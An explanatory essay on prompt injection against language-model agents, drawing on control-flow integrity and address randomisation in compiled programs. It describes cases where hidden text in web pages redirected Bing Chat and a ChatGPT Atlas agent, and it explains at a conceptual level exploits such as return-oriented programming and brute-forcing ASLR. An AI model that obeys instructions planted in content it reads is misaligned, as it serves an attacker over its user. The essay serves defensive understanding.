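# Control-flow integrity and randomised code layout as models for defending language-model agents against prompt injection

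## How data can take control of a program or a language model

An attacker who can send input to a faulty program can sometimes choose what the program does next. Control-flow integrity (CFI) and address space layout randomisation (ASLR) defend against this in compiled programs, which run directly on a computer's processor. CFI confines execution to paths in a map fixed in advance. ASLR places code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so that the attacker cannot tell where they are. Since about 2022, applications built on large language models have faced a similar problem called prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model act on the attacker's wishes instead of its user's or developer's. Researchers looking for a defence have sometimes borrowed terms and sometimes mechanisms from software security.

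### Memory, return addresses and the overflowing buffer

A computer keeps a program's instructions and data in the same memory, both as patterns of bits. A pattern becomes an instruction when the processor fetches it as one, since nothing in the pattern itself marks it as an instruction or as somebody's surname. When a program starts, the operating system gives it a region for its code and fixed data, a heap for memory that the program requests while running, and a stack, which keeps track of function calls.

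The classic attack happens on the stack. When one function (a self-contained piece of a program) calls another, the processor writes a return address onto the stack. This is the place in the code where execution should resume once the called function has finished. The called function then stores its own variables next to the return address, so text typed by a user can be a few bytes away from the address that determines where the program goes next.

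*Program hijacking* (Krzyzanowski, 2024) explains what happens when the space for that input is too small. Suppose a programmer sets aside a 128-byte space, called a buffer, for a line of text and fills it with strcpy, a standard copying function in the language C. strcpy receives the starting addresses of the input and the buffer but not their sizes, so it copies until the input ends. Input that doesn't fit overwrites the neighbouring variables and eventually the return address. An accidental overflow usually crashes the program, because the processor tries to resume at a meaningless address. But an attacker can choose the bytes so that the new return address is valid. In the oldest form of the attack, the input also contains machine code and the new address points back into the buffer, so the processor executes part of the input as code when the function that called strcpy returns.

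*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) splits a control-flow hijack, the kind of attack that such an overflow begins, into six steps: (1) a pointer (a stored memory address) becomes invalid; (2) the program writes through it; (3) the write corrupts an address that governs control flow; (4) the attacker supplies the address of the code to run instead; (5) the program jumps to the corrupted address; and (6) the attacker's chosen code executes. A defence can intervene at any step. ASLR works on the fourth, by making the right address hard to know, and CFI on the fifth, by checking the jump. Neither corrects the original mistake. The paper also points out that an attacker may not need a hijack, because an overflow that changes a variable recording whether the user is an administrator leaves every jump in the program as written.

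### Non-executable data and the reuse of existing code

The first widely adopted defence blocked the last step of the attack by preventing memory that holds data from running as code, so machine code smuggled into a buffer could not execute. An early patch by the researcher known as Solar Designer made only the stack non-executable. The PaX project then produced a fuller version for Linux, in which no region of memory may be both writable and executable. Intel and AMD made this rule easy to enforce in 2004, when they added a bit to their processors' memory tables that forbids execution page by page. Windows, Linux and macOS all came to support it. Szekeres and colleagues call the rule low-overhead and practical, except in web browsers, which compile JavaScript into machine code as they run and so must write code and then execute it.

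Attackers could already get around this defence by pointing the return address at existing code, and a large program contains plenty that is useful to them. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes a function that runs an operating-system command. An attacker who overwrites the return address with that function's location and puts suitable arguments on the stack can run a command without adding any instructions. Solar Designer described this approach, the return-to-libc attack, in 1997, seven years before the hardware bit arrived.

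In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues generalised the trick by chaining together short runs of existing instructions that each end in a "return". The attacker fills the stack with a list of addresses, and each return instruction fetches the next address, so the stack works as a program built from these fragments. Intel's x86 processors offer more fragments than programmers intended, because instructions vary in length and a jump into the middle of one can yield a different valid instruction. Roemer and colleagues found enough fragments in the C library alone to perform any computation, on two very different processor designs. They acknowledge that this generality mattered in practice only on unusual machines, such as a voting machine whose memory protections nobody could switch off. On other machines, an attacker could use a short chain of reused code to make the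 operating system mark some memory as executable again, a method an earlier researcher had shown in 1999.

Making data non-executable stopped injected bytes from running, but attackers could still carry out malicious computation by reusing the program's own code. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that no policy can stop code reuse at the final step of an attack, since a processor cannot block a program's own valid code. Defenders therefore turned to the earlier steps, where ASLR and CFI operate. The bugs themselves remain common. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) were still jointly warning that attackers use buffer overflows to compromise software.

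### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

A language model generates a reply one token at a time and has no stack or return address. A token is a chunk of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a likely next one. The software around it then appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again.

The context window limits how long the sequence can grow, and it holds everything the model can use in a given exchange apart from what it learned in training. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the window holds up to a million tokens on current models, and everything in a request counts toward it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the descriptions of available tools, documents, images, and the results that tools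 send back. An email from a stranger and the developer's rule about how to treat such emails therefore reach the model as parts of one sequence, which is the shared channel.

A model that only produces text can do little more than mislead a reader. An agent can do more because it uses tools, which are ordinary functions such as one that fetches a web page or sends an email. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model cannot run the tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, and conventional software carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation.

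When a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the request and the tool descriptions enter the model's context window. The model emits a tool call naming the fetching function and the page's address. The surrounding software downloads the page and appends its text to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces either a summary or another tool call. Its next action therefore depends on the page author's words as well as the user's.

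### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection the attacker types into the application, for instance to get a customer-service bot to drop the rules in its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection the attacker instead leaves text in a web page, document or email for somebody else's model to read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on products of the time, including the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could summarise the page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors was enough to change the sidebar's behaviour.

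DeepakNess' *ChatGPT Atlas prompt injection demonstration* shows the mechanism in a later, harmless case. Someone opened a long online document in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, and asked the agent to analyse it. Invisible text at the top of the document told any system analysing the page to reply with a certain silly phrase. The agent replied with that phrase and gave no analysis. Nobody had broken into the browser; the software put the page's text in the context window, and the output followed that text instead of the user's request. This single demonstration does not show how often such text works.

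If the same loop includes a tool for sending email, that route can end in a sent email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats injection into agents as a problem of authorisation, meaning who may cause which action, and sets aside what the model says. It also regards indirect injection as the harder kind for agents. Indirect injection is also the kind more similar to a buffer overflow, because in both the attacker's input arrives as material that somebody else's software has to process.

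### Where the comparison comes from

When the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command, so that the database runs part of the text. A few months later, Greshake and colleagues wrote that when a model retrieves documents, processing untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

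The security writer Bruce Schneier gives a more general account in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security. In the 1960s, AT&T controlled its telephone switches with tones sent on the same line as callers' voices, so people could make free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the right tone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the weakness remained until the 1980s, when a new signalling system sent commands on a separate channel from speech. Schneier puts buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection in the same family, because in each a computer treats data as instructions.

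But Schneier did not think the telephone company's cure was available for language models. People want the text they supply to change what the model does, so mixing data with control is part of the product. He therefore expected piecemeal defences, such as limits on what a model can reach, but left open that researchers may one day separate the two paths. By 2026 his emphasis had moved to what happens after the injection. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) treat injection as the first step in a longer attack that runs through privilege escalation to the attacker's final objective, and they argue that defenders can intervene at each step. Szekeres and colleagues had broken down the memory attack in much the same way.

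*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM*, published in December 2025 by Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, extends the analogy to computer memory. It covers shared memory, buffer overflows, non-executable regions and return-oriented programming, then many other cases, before turning to prompt injection. It concludes from this history that filters that look for malicious code will not transfer to language models, because almost any English sentence can serve as an instruction to a model. It also concludes that guardrails must be outside the model, preferably as conventional software with hard-coded rules that restrict what the agent may do.

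Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) draw a less favourable lesson from the same history in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*. They also liken prompt injection to memory corruption, but conclude that defenders lose an arms race in which code and data have no clear boundary, and should change the environment instead. Their model is the memory-safe programming language, which rules out the overflow altogether. On that reading, CFI and ASLR belong to a long arms race that patching never won. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) includes mitigations of this sort in a layered defence, though it uses the parallel with buffer overflow only as explanation and not in its formal proof. Narisetty and colleagues are somewhere in between. They review overflows, SQL injection and a similar attack on web pages, and find that "detection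 lost and structure won". Their table lists what fixed each problem, and the entry for prompt injection is "open".

### A bug in one case, normal operation in the other

Unlike prompt injection, a memory attack needs a programming bug. Krzyzanowski blames hijacking on sloppy programming, and a programmer can fix any one overflow by checking the length of the input before copying it. After that fix, the same bytes are just an overlong name. The programmer never meant a name to overwrite a return address, so a defence can look for that overwrite as a departure from the program's intended behaviour.

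A model that reads an instruction in a web page has suffered no such fault. It computes the next token from the text so far, which includes the page. This is central to the argument against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection that David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He observes that databases and processors handle data and instructions differently, so mitigations for SQL injection and buffer overflows can enforce that distinction. A language model makes no such distinction internally. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that has been tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C doubts that a language model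 can be, so he advises developers to put deterministic limits on what the system can do and to accept that some risk will remain.

The closest precedents to prompt injection in CERT.at's catalogue are design decisions, such as Microsoft's choice to let office documents carry small programs called macros. Careful coding would not have prevented the infections that followed. Microsoft could at least switch macros off by default, and most people's documents still worked, but a language model that ignored all instructions in its input would be useless.

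This difference is less discouraging for an agent than for a model alone. The software that carries out an agent's tool calls is still conventional code, which can check a proposed action against a list or reject a parameter. Defenders can therefore add a CFI-like check there, and they can randomise parts of the prompt much as an operating system randomises addresses. It is harder to tell whether either measure deserves as much confidence as the binary defence it is modelled on. CFI depends on someone being able to specify the permitted paths before the attacker's input arrives, and ASLR depends on the attacker being unable to learn the secret or succeed without it. To judge the agent versions, we need to know what the binary defences guaranteed, on what assumptions, and whether those assumptions hold when instructions and data reach a model as one stream of text.

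## Control-flow integrity in compiled programs

By 2005 attackers had found a way round every deployed defence against control-flow hijacking. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) partly blamed these failures on designers who lacked a realistic model of the attacker and relied on unstated assumptions. They proposed that execution must follow a path through a control-flow graph that exists before the program starts, a rule simple enough to support formal proofs.

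### The graph, the labels and the checks

A control-flow graph has a node for each stretch of code that runs straight through, and an edge wherever control may pass from one stretch to another. The graph can come from source code, machine code, recordings of the program in use, or a handwritten policy. Abadi and colleagues worked on compiled Windows programs, using a Microsoft tool called Vulcan to derive the graph from the machine code and add the checks to the program, so they didn't need the source code.

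Most jumps need no check while the program runs. An instruction that always calls the same function has its destination written in the code, so a verifier can check it once in advance. The dangerous jumps are computed jumps, whose destinations the program looks up at run time. These include function returns, for which the processor fetches the return address from the stack, and calls through a function pointer, which is a variable that holds the address of a function.

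The tool writes a number, called a label or ID, at every place where the graph allows a computed jump to land, and inserts a check just before each such jump. The check compares the label at the place the jump is about to go with the expected label, and stops the program if they differ. In the basic scheme, all the destinations that one jump is allowed to reach carry the same label.

The paper's example is a function called sort2, which sorts two lists of numbers. It calls a general sorting function, sort, once for each list and passes it the address of a comparison function, which is lt ("less than") for the first list and gt ("greater than") for the second. The labels are arbitrary numbers.

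| Label | Where it stands | What checks for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | At the start of lt and the start of gt | The call in sort that goes through the function pointer |
| 23 | In sort, just after that call | The returns at the end of lt and gt |
| 55 | In sort2, after each of its two calls to sort | The return at the end of sort |

When sort2 calls sort, no check runs, because that destination is fixed in the code. When sort compares two numbers, it checks the address in the function pointer, finds 17 there and makes the call. When the comparison function finishes, it finds 23 at its return address and returns to sort. When sort finishes, it finds 55 at its own return address and returns to sort2.

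Suppose an attacker overwrites the function pointer with the address of the library function that runs operating-system commands. That function does not start with the label 17, so the program stops before the call. But if the attacker changes the pointer from lt to gt, the check passes and the first list comes out in the wrong order. The label 55 also appears in two places, so an attacker who alters the return address during the first call to sort can send control to the point after the second call, and the program never sorts the second list. The graph permits both jumps, even though the programmer did not intend them at those moments.

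### An attacker who controls all of data memory

Abadi and colleagues use a deliberately harsh threat model, in which the attacker always has full control of the program's data memory, including the stack, the heap, every return address and every stored function pointer. They concede that this may look pessimistic, but it means the defender doesn't have to guess which bug the attacker will find or how much memory that bug exposes.

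The checks work against such an attacker because the label at the destination and the number in the check are both stored in the program's code, not in data memory. The attacker can change where a pointer points but cannot change the code at that address. To prevent the attacker from swapping the address between the check and the jump, the rewritten program copies the address into a processor register before checking it. The design assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the few registers that the checks use.

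The authors proved that this works on a simplified machine. They describe the machine's state by its code memory Mc, its data memory Md, its registers R and its program counter pc, which holds the address of the current instruction. The machine can take a normal step (→n), in which it executes an instruction, or an attack step (→a), which in its simplest form is:

(Mc | Md, R, pc) →a (Mc | Md′, R, pc)

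Here Md′ can be anything, and the full version also lets the attacker change most registers. The theorem is that in any sequence of states S0 → S1 → … → Sn that begins at the start of a correctly rewritten program, each step is either an attack step, which leaves pc unchanged, or a normal step to an address that the graph allows next. An attacker can therefore change data memory arbitrarily between any two instructions and still cannot make the program execute an instruction off the graph.

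*A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) gives the full treatment. Its simplified machine has no threads, virtual memory or dynamically loaded libraries, and the paper does not attempt the same proof for real x86 processors. The theorem constrains only the program counter, not the values that the program computes with.

### Three assumptions and the rejected secret

The guarantee depends on unique labels, non-writable code and non-executable data.

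Labels must be unique because the check compares only bit patterns. If the pattern for 17 also occurred elsewhere in the code, an attacker could jump there and pass the check. A 32-bit label has about four billion possible values, so the tool can easily pick ones that appear nowhere else in a program of reasonable size. The check itself also needs the label for its comparison, and storing it there directly could create an unwanted landing place inside the check. One of the paper's designs avoids this by storing the label minus one and adding one at run time.

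Code must be non-writable because otherwise an attacker could overwrite the check. Most systems in 2005 already enforced this, except while loading libraries or generating new code.

Data must be non-executable because an attacker who controls data memory could otherwise create a valid destination there. The attacker could write the expected label, 17, followed by machine code, and direct the function pointer to that spot. The check would pass, and the program would jump into the attacker's code. The program must also be unable to make system calls that would switch this protection off.

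Abadi and colleagues also considered using CFI without non-executable data. It might still work if the labels were random numbers from a large enough set and the attacker did not know them. An attacker who planted code in data memory would have to guess the label in front of it, and with 32-bit random labels a blind guess would have about a one in four billion chance of being right. But an attacker who could read one label from memory would not need to guess. Abadi and colleagues called this defence "probabilistic", compared it to other schemes built on secrets, and dropped it because "a lucky, persistent, or knowledgeable attacker will still succeed".

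For machines whose hardware could not make data non-executable, they preferred to enforce the rule in software. An extra instruction before each computed jump sets the leading bits of the address to a fixed value, so the jump can land only in the region reserved for code. This slows the program somewhat but requires no secret.

The same labels can therefore support two different defences. If another mechanism prevents data from being executed, an attacker gains nothing by knowing the labels, but without one the defence depends entirely on keeping them secret. A language model's context window has no region that hardware marks as non-executable, so a scheme that labels the text inside it starts out closer to the secret-label variant that Abadi and colleagues rejected.

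### What the first version cost and what it missed

On standard benchmark programs, the rewritten versions took 16% longer to run on average. Some showed no measurable slowdown, while the worst case, a chess program, took 45% longer. The program files grew by about 8%. An earlier system that enforced control-flow rules by interpreting programs as they ran had more than doubled the chess program's running time. Later designs generally slow programs less, and Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance*, put the usual slowdown at 0% to 20%.

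To estimate the security benefit, Abadi and colleagues examined well-known exploits by hand, including those of the Blaster and Slammer worms, and found that nearly all of them had to leave the graph. They also ran a suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests, extended to cover the reuse of existing code, and CFI stopped every one. Exploits they wrote for a short vulnerable function succeeded on Windows XP with non-executable data switched on, but CFI blocked them, even with a crude graph, because they depended on jumping into the middle of a function.

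The exceptions were the Nimda worm and a few similar exploits. These took advantage of programs that misread an input string, such as a web address, and so launched the Windows command shell. The program reached the launch by a route the graph allowed, but with an argument it should have refused. The authors said that CFI would not have stopped these attacks or any other exploit that stays within the graph.

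The designers made this assessment themselves, mostly by inspecting attacks written before CFI existed. It shows that hijackers in 2005 usually took paths outside the control-flow graph. It does not show whether they had to, which depended heavily on how closely the graph matched the program.

### Coarse and fine graphs

Enforcing a graph with a missing edge would crash a program that was behaving correctly, so an analysis has to include any edge it can't rule out. In a small example from Burow and colleagues, a function calls foo through a pointer in one branch and bar through the same pointer in another. A person reading the code can tell which call goes where, but an analysis that groups functions by type allows both functions at both places because their types match. They call such a set of interchangeable destinations an equivalence class, and note that every known method of analysis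 produces some unnecessary edges.

Programmers can make control-flow integrity more precise with extra work. For instance, Abadi and colleagues suggest duplicating a heavily used function so that each copy has its own short list of places to return to. The least precise option is to use a single label for every permitted destination in the program. Abadi and colleagues thought that even this would "yield significant guarantees", since it still rules out jumps into the middle of functions.

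*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) undercut their optimism about crude graphs. It tested a tiny, deliberately buggy program, linked to the usual system libraries, under a policy with just three equivalence classes. The policy eliminated 99% of possible destinations by the standard measure, which averages the reduction over all computed jumps. But 19,611 destinations remained, and the researchers could still run any code they liked. An attacker needs only a handful of useful destinations, so the percentage eliminated is a poor measure of safety.

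Researchers usually call a policy like this coarse-grained and a more precise one fine-grained, though Burow and colleagues complain that people use the terms inconsistently. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) adopt a workable distinction in *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice*. A coarse-grained scheme has the same number of equivalence classes, usually a small one, whatever the program, whereas in a fine-grained scheme the number depends on the program, so each computed jump can have its own set of targets.

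Burow and colleagues proposed a better measure than the average, which divides the number of equivalence classes by the size of the largest class. A program with 100 classes, the largest of which has 50 members, would score 2, while a program with a single class of 1,000 would score 0.001. The formula penalises a large class because an attacker can target it directly. In their measurements on one benchmark, more careful analysis produced more classes but still left some about as large as the single class that the crudest method produced. They acknowledge that the formula does not account for whether a class contains anything dangerous.

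### The shadow stack

Returns are especially hard to describe with a fixed graph. A program may call its memory-allocation function from thousands of places, and the graph has to let the function return to any of them. Only a return to the most recent caller is correct, but a fixed graph does not record which caller that was. Labels do not help either, because every place that calls the function has to carry the same label.

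A shadow stack supplies the missing record by storing a second copy of the return address in a protected area of memory whenever the program calls a function. When the function finishes, the program either compares the two copies or, as in the 2005 version, uses the protected one. In the sort2 example, this prevents sort from returning from its first call to the point after the second call.

The second copy is useful only if the attacker cannot reach it, and the attacker in this model controls ordinary data memory. Abadi and colleagues put the shadow stack in a separate memory segment, an isolation feature of x86 processors, and used CFI to ensure that only the call and return code could access that segment. CFI with this shadow stack slowed the benchmarks by 21% on average, compared with 16% for CFI alone. Earlier protected shadow stacks had made programs 8 to 20 times slower.

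When an error occurs, a program may abandon several unfinished functions at once and resume in one that called them. Practical shadow stacks therefore often accept a return to any function still waiting on the stack. An attacker can exploit this leniency to cut functions short, but not to send control to an unrelated part of the program.

### Control-flow bending

In the case that Szekeres and colleagues raised, an attacker overwrites the record of who is an administrator. This is a non-control-data attack, which corrupts ordinary data without changing any stored code address. Control flow may still change, because the program takes the administrator's branch. Carlini and colleagues use the term "data-only" for non-control-data attacks in which the whole sequence of executed instructions could also have occurred in a run without an attack. For example, a program that was already going to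 launch another program launches the attacker's choice instead.

Control-flow bending is broader because the attacker may also change return addresses and function pointers, provided that the control-flow graph allows each new destination. Each jump is allowed, but the whole sequence may be one that no normal run would produce. Switching lt for gt in the sorting example is a small, harmless example of control-flow bending.

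Carlini and colleagues examined how far such attacks could go against the best possible graph, which contains a jump only if some normal run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build this "fully-precise static CFI", so they checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurred in normal use. They also assumed a weaker attacker than the 2005 threat model allows, one who could write anywhere in memory but only at one moment.

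They studied six widely used programs, and powerful attacks remained possible in five of them. In the sixth, Apache, CFI stopped the particular bug from giving the attacker any useful control, but an attacker who gained control of memory in some other way could still run arbitrary code. The last two columns of the table assume that the attacker has control of memory.

| Program | Did the bug they examined give control of memory? | Arbitrary code without a shadow stack? | Arbitrary code with a shadow stack? |
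| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (document viewer) | Unknown | Yes | No |
| MySQL (database client) | Unknown | Yes | No |

The shadow stack prevented arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs, but attackers could still read and leak memory in all six. The figure of five should be treated with some caution because the researchers could not reproduce the published exploits for Xpdf and MySQL, and had to assume that an attacker could write to memory. A "no" in the table also means only that the researchers found no way to carry out the attack.

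Carlini and colleagues explain nginx's result by how it divides its work. A master process launches other programs, while separate worker processes handle visitors' requests. No path in the control-flow graph leads from a worker's code to the launching function, so with a shadow stack in place, an attacker inside a worker has no permitted route to it. smbclient, by contrast, exists to carry out whatever file commands the user types, so its graph already leads to everything an attacker would want to do with those files. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI adds almost nothing there. The strength of CFI therefore depends as much on the program's purpose as on the precision of its graph.

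They concluded that CFI is not secure without protection for returns and is only partly secure with a shadow stack. The combination forces attackers to tailor their work to each program and can make particular bugs useless to them. They recommended also protecting data, so that attackers cannot corrupt what a program passes to its most powerful functions.

### Where CFI runs today

Processors now do some of this work in hardware. *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (Mhassni, 2026) describes Intel's version, which has been in its chips since 2020 and has two parts. The first is a shadow stack, which halts a return if the two copies of the return address differ. The second is indirect branch tracking, which requires every computed jump or call to land on a special marker instruction. Each processor mode has only one kind of marker, so indirect branch tracking amounts to CFI with a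 single label.

Operating systems differ in their support for these features. According to Mhassni's summary from July 2026, Windows supports the shadow stack for both ordinary programs and its kernel, the core of the operating system, while Linux supports it only for ordinary programs. Linux uses branch tracking in its kernel but does not offer it to ordinary programs. In *Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking*, Patel (2026) expressed surprise at this omission, and submitted changes to fix it in May. Instead of branch tracking, Windows uses its own software check, Control Flow Guard, which is also coarse.

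Other chip designs have close equivalents. Arm processors have landing markers, and Apple's chips use cryptographic codes to protect stored addresses. Arm has also designed a hardware shadow stack, but Linux Plumbers Conference's *Guarded Control Stack on arm64* (2025) reported that no chips with it were available yet. Linus Torvalds merged support for landing markers and shadow stacks on the open RISC-V design into Linux 7.0 in February 2026, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/arch/riscv/kernel/usercfi.c*.

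Intel has tested its shadow stack against a working remote exploit for the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system, which the security firm Calif had used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write. Intel wrote trial patches that added shadow-stack support to the kernel. The attack succeeded when the feature was off, but the processor halted at the first corrupted return address when it was on. The test covered only one exploit, which was not designed to get past a shadow stack. Mhassni also mentions 2026 research that found a way around Intel's protections through the Linux code for handling crashes; the researchers then helped to patch that code.

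Finer checks come from compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code. The scheme in the Linux kernel derives directly from the 2005 labels. The compiler computes a number from each function's type (the kinds of value it takes and returns) and stores it just before the function. Before calling a function through a pointer, the code checks that the stored number matches the one for the intended function type. A call meant for a function that takes an integer therefore cannot reach one that takes text. But as Alden (2026) points out in *Kernel control-flow-integrity support comes to GCC*, an attacker can still redirect the call to any other function of the same type.

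The Clang compiler has supported this scheme since 2022. GCC, the other main compiler for Linux, did not yet support it in mid-2026. *KCFI Comes to GCC* (Cook, 2026) lists fourteen versions of the necessary changes, the latest from July, and Cook hoped to get the changes into test releases soon. Alden reported in February that they would probably appear in GCC 17.

Software on people's devices can lack CFI even though compilers offer it. Becker, Hollick and Classen examined more than 77,000 files from 33 Android system images in 2024 and found that, depending on the version, up to 94% of programs and 93% of libraries had no CFI. Every program they analysed relied on at least one unprotected library. Clang's scheme allows any call into such a library because it has no information about which destinations there are valid, so one unprotected library can undo much of the protection elsewhere.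 On Windows, under 3% of files were unprotected, though most of the protected files used the coarse scheme.

The Android study also found that some of these systems compromise on how they protect returns. They use Clang's software shadow stack for Arm processors, which sits in ordinary writable memory and is safe only while its location stays secret. The program keeps the address in a register that the attacker is not supposed to be able to read. Becker, Hollick and Classen judge this too weak for the attacker that CFI assumes, who can read memory and search for the shadow stack.

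## Randomised layout and other secrets in compiled programs

ASLR, like the hidden shadow stack on those Android systems, depends on the attacker not knowing where things are in memory. Without ASLR, an operating system tends to load a given version of a program at the same addresses on every machine, so an attacker can work out an exploit once and reuse it elsewhere. OSv, a small operating system, still lacked ASLR when Wollman and Hastings (2026) studied it in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*. They found that its memory layout was nearly identical from one copy to the next, and they added ASLR.

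### What moves, and when

The PaX project, which made data non-executable on Linux, also built an early version of ASLR. Its design document divides a program's memory into three areas. The first holds the program's own code, its fixed data and the heap. The second holds shared libraries, such as libc, and extra memory that the program requests as it runs. The third is the stack. When a program starts, the operating system shifts each whole area by its own random amount, so the distances between items within an area stay the same.

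The entropy of a shift is its number of random bits, and N bits give 2^N equally likely positions. On 32-bit Intel processors, PaX randomises 24 bits for the stack and 16 for each of the other two areas. Memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes, which fixes the lowest 12 bits of the shift for those two areas, and PaX keeps the top four bits fixed so that programs have room for large blocks of memory.

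With ASLR on, a return-to-libc attacker has to guess the libc function's location from 65,536 possibilities (16 bits). An attacker who also needs a stack address has to guess both random offsets, which total 40 bits.

A wrong guess usually crashes the program, because most addresses aren't mapped to memory and many of the others hold data that the processor isn't allowed to execute. In either case, the processor raises a fault and the operating system ends the program. If nobody restarts it, the attacker gets only one guess, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right.

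### The odds of a correct guess

Servers usually restart after a crash, and the attacker's odds then depend on whether the new copy has a new layout. Many server programs have a parent process that hands each visitor to a child process. If the parent creates children by copying itself, the replacement for a crashed child has the same layout. A program gets a new layout when the operating system loads it afresh.

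With a fixed layout, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. After *a* attempts, up to a maximum of 2^N, the probability of success is

a / 2^N

If the operating system redraws the layout after every crash, there is nothing to cross off. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − 2^−N, whatever happened before, so the probability of at least one success in *a* attempts is

1 − (1 − 2^−N)^a

With 16 random bits, the two formulas give these probabilities:

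| Attempts | Fixed layout | Layout redrawn each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 16,384 | 25% | 22% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 86% |

An attacker needs about 32,768 attempts on average to defeat a fixed layout and is certain to succeed by the 65,536th. If the layout keeps changing, the average rises to 65,536 and no number of attempts guarantees success. Redrawing the layout therefore doubles the expected number of attempts, as adding one more random bit would.

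### Breaking a 32-bit server in 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tried this on an Apache web server protected by both ASLR and non-executable data. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one modelled on a real bug in an Oracle module. Their exploit needed only the position of the library area, which meant guessing 16 bits. Apache replaced each crashed child process with another that had the same layout. In ten trials, they gained control of the server in 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

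They then looked for ways to strengthen ASLR on 32-bit machines and found little that helped. Redrawing the layout more often would add at most one bit of security. Randomising the top four bits of the address as well would make the search 16 times longer, but only raise it from 216 seconds to about an hour. Shuffling the functions within a library would hinder attacks that need several of them, but would not make any single function harder to find.

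PaX had recommended pairing ASLR with software that detects and responds to repeated crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that such a monitor could respond sensibly. An administrator who receives an alert is unlikely to diagnose the problem in under four minutes. If the monitor shuts the server down instead, anyone who can crash the server can also take it offline, and Shacham and colleagues cited an estimate that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. A monitor that allows occasional crashes lets an attacker guess slowly. If it reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine attempts a minute and complete 32,768 attempts in about two and a half days. That is much longer than 216 seconds, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix the bug.

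### What 64-bit machines changed

Shacham and colleagues thought moving to 64-bit processors was the most promising solution. They expected these processors to allow at least 40 bits of randomness, enough to rule out guessing over a network. At 300 attempts a second against a changing layout, a 40-bit search would take more than a century on average.

Actual systems have fewer random bits. A typical 64-bit Intel processor uses only 48 bits of an address. One of these separates the operating system's memory from the program's, and 12 give the position within a page, so at most 35 are left to randomise. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) collected millions of addresses from desktop systems to measure how random they were. The position of a program's own code had 28.8 bits of randomness on Linux, 17 on Windows 11, and fewer than 12 on macOS on an Apple M1 computer, which is less than PaX provided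 on 32-bit machines twenty years earlier. Libraries on Windows 11 had 19 bits. Windows and macOS also chose the libraries' positions only when the computer started, so an attacker already running one program on the machine could use it to find the libraries in another.

Even on Linux, a change made for speed undid much of the benefit of randomisation. From version 5.18, Linux aligned libraries larger than 2 megabytes to coarser boundaries, which left fewer places to put them and reduced the entropy of the main C library's position from 28.8 bits to 19. The researchers tested the effect with an exploit for an old, vulnerable version of sudo, a tool that runs commands as an administrator. Over 500 runs, the exploit needed 555,765 attempts on average, close to the 524,288 expected from the formula for 19 bits and a changing layout. That took about 33 minutes, or four minutes with eight copies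 running in parallel. At 28.8 bits, a single copy would have needed nearly three weeks.

These measurements covered particular versions, but more recent work gives a similar range. *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes encrypting pointers instead, puts the entropy of current ASLR at 19 to 28 bits. Blind guessing is slow and very noisy at 28 bits, but still practical at 19 bits against a program that keeps restarting.

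The formulas also count only the bits that an attacker has to guess. PaX recognised early on that an attacker who can fill a stretch of memory with copies of the same data doesn't need to guess an exact address. *The Illusion of Randomness* gives a Linux example from 2023 where repeated copies reduced a search of 24.5 bits to a one-in-4,096 chance per attempt. At 300 attempts a second, the attack takes about 14 seconds.

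### One leaked address

Extra entropy doesn't help if the program reveals where its code is. Suppose an attacker knows from a public copy of a library that one function starts 100,000 bytes in and another 250,000 bytes in. ASLR shifts both by the same amount, whether that amount has 16 random bits or 60. If a bug reveals the current address of the first function, the attacker can add 150,000 to get the address of the second, and can find everything else in the library the same way.

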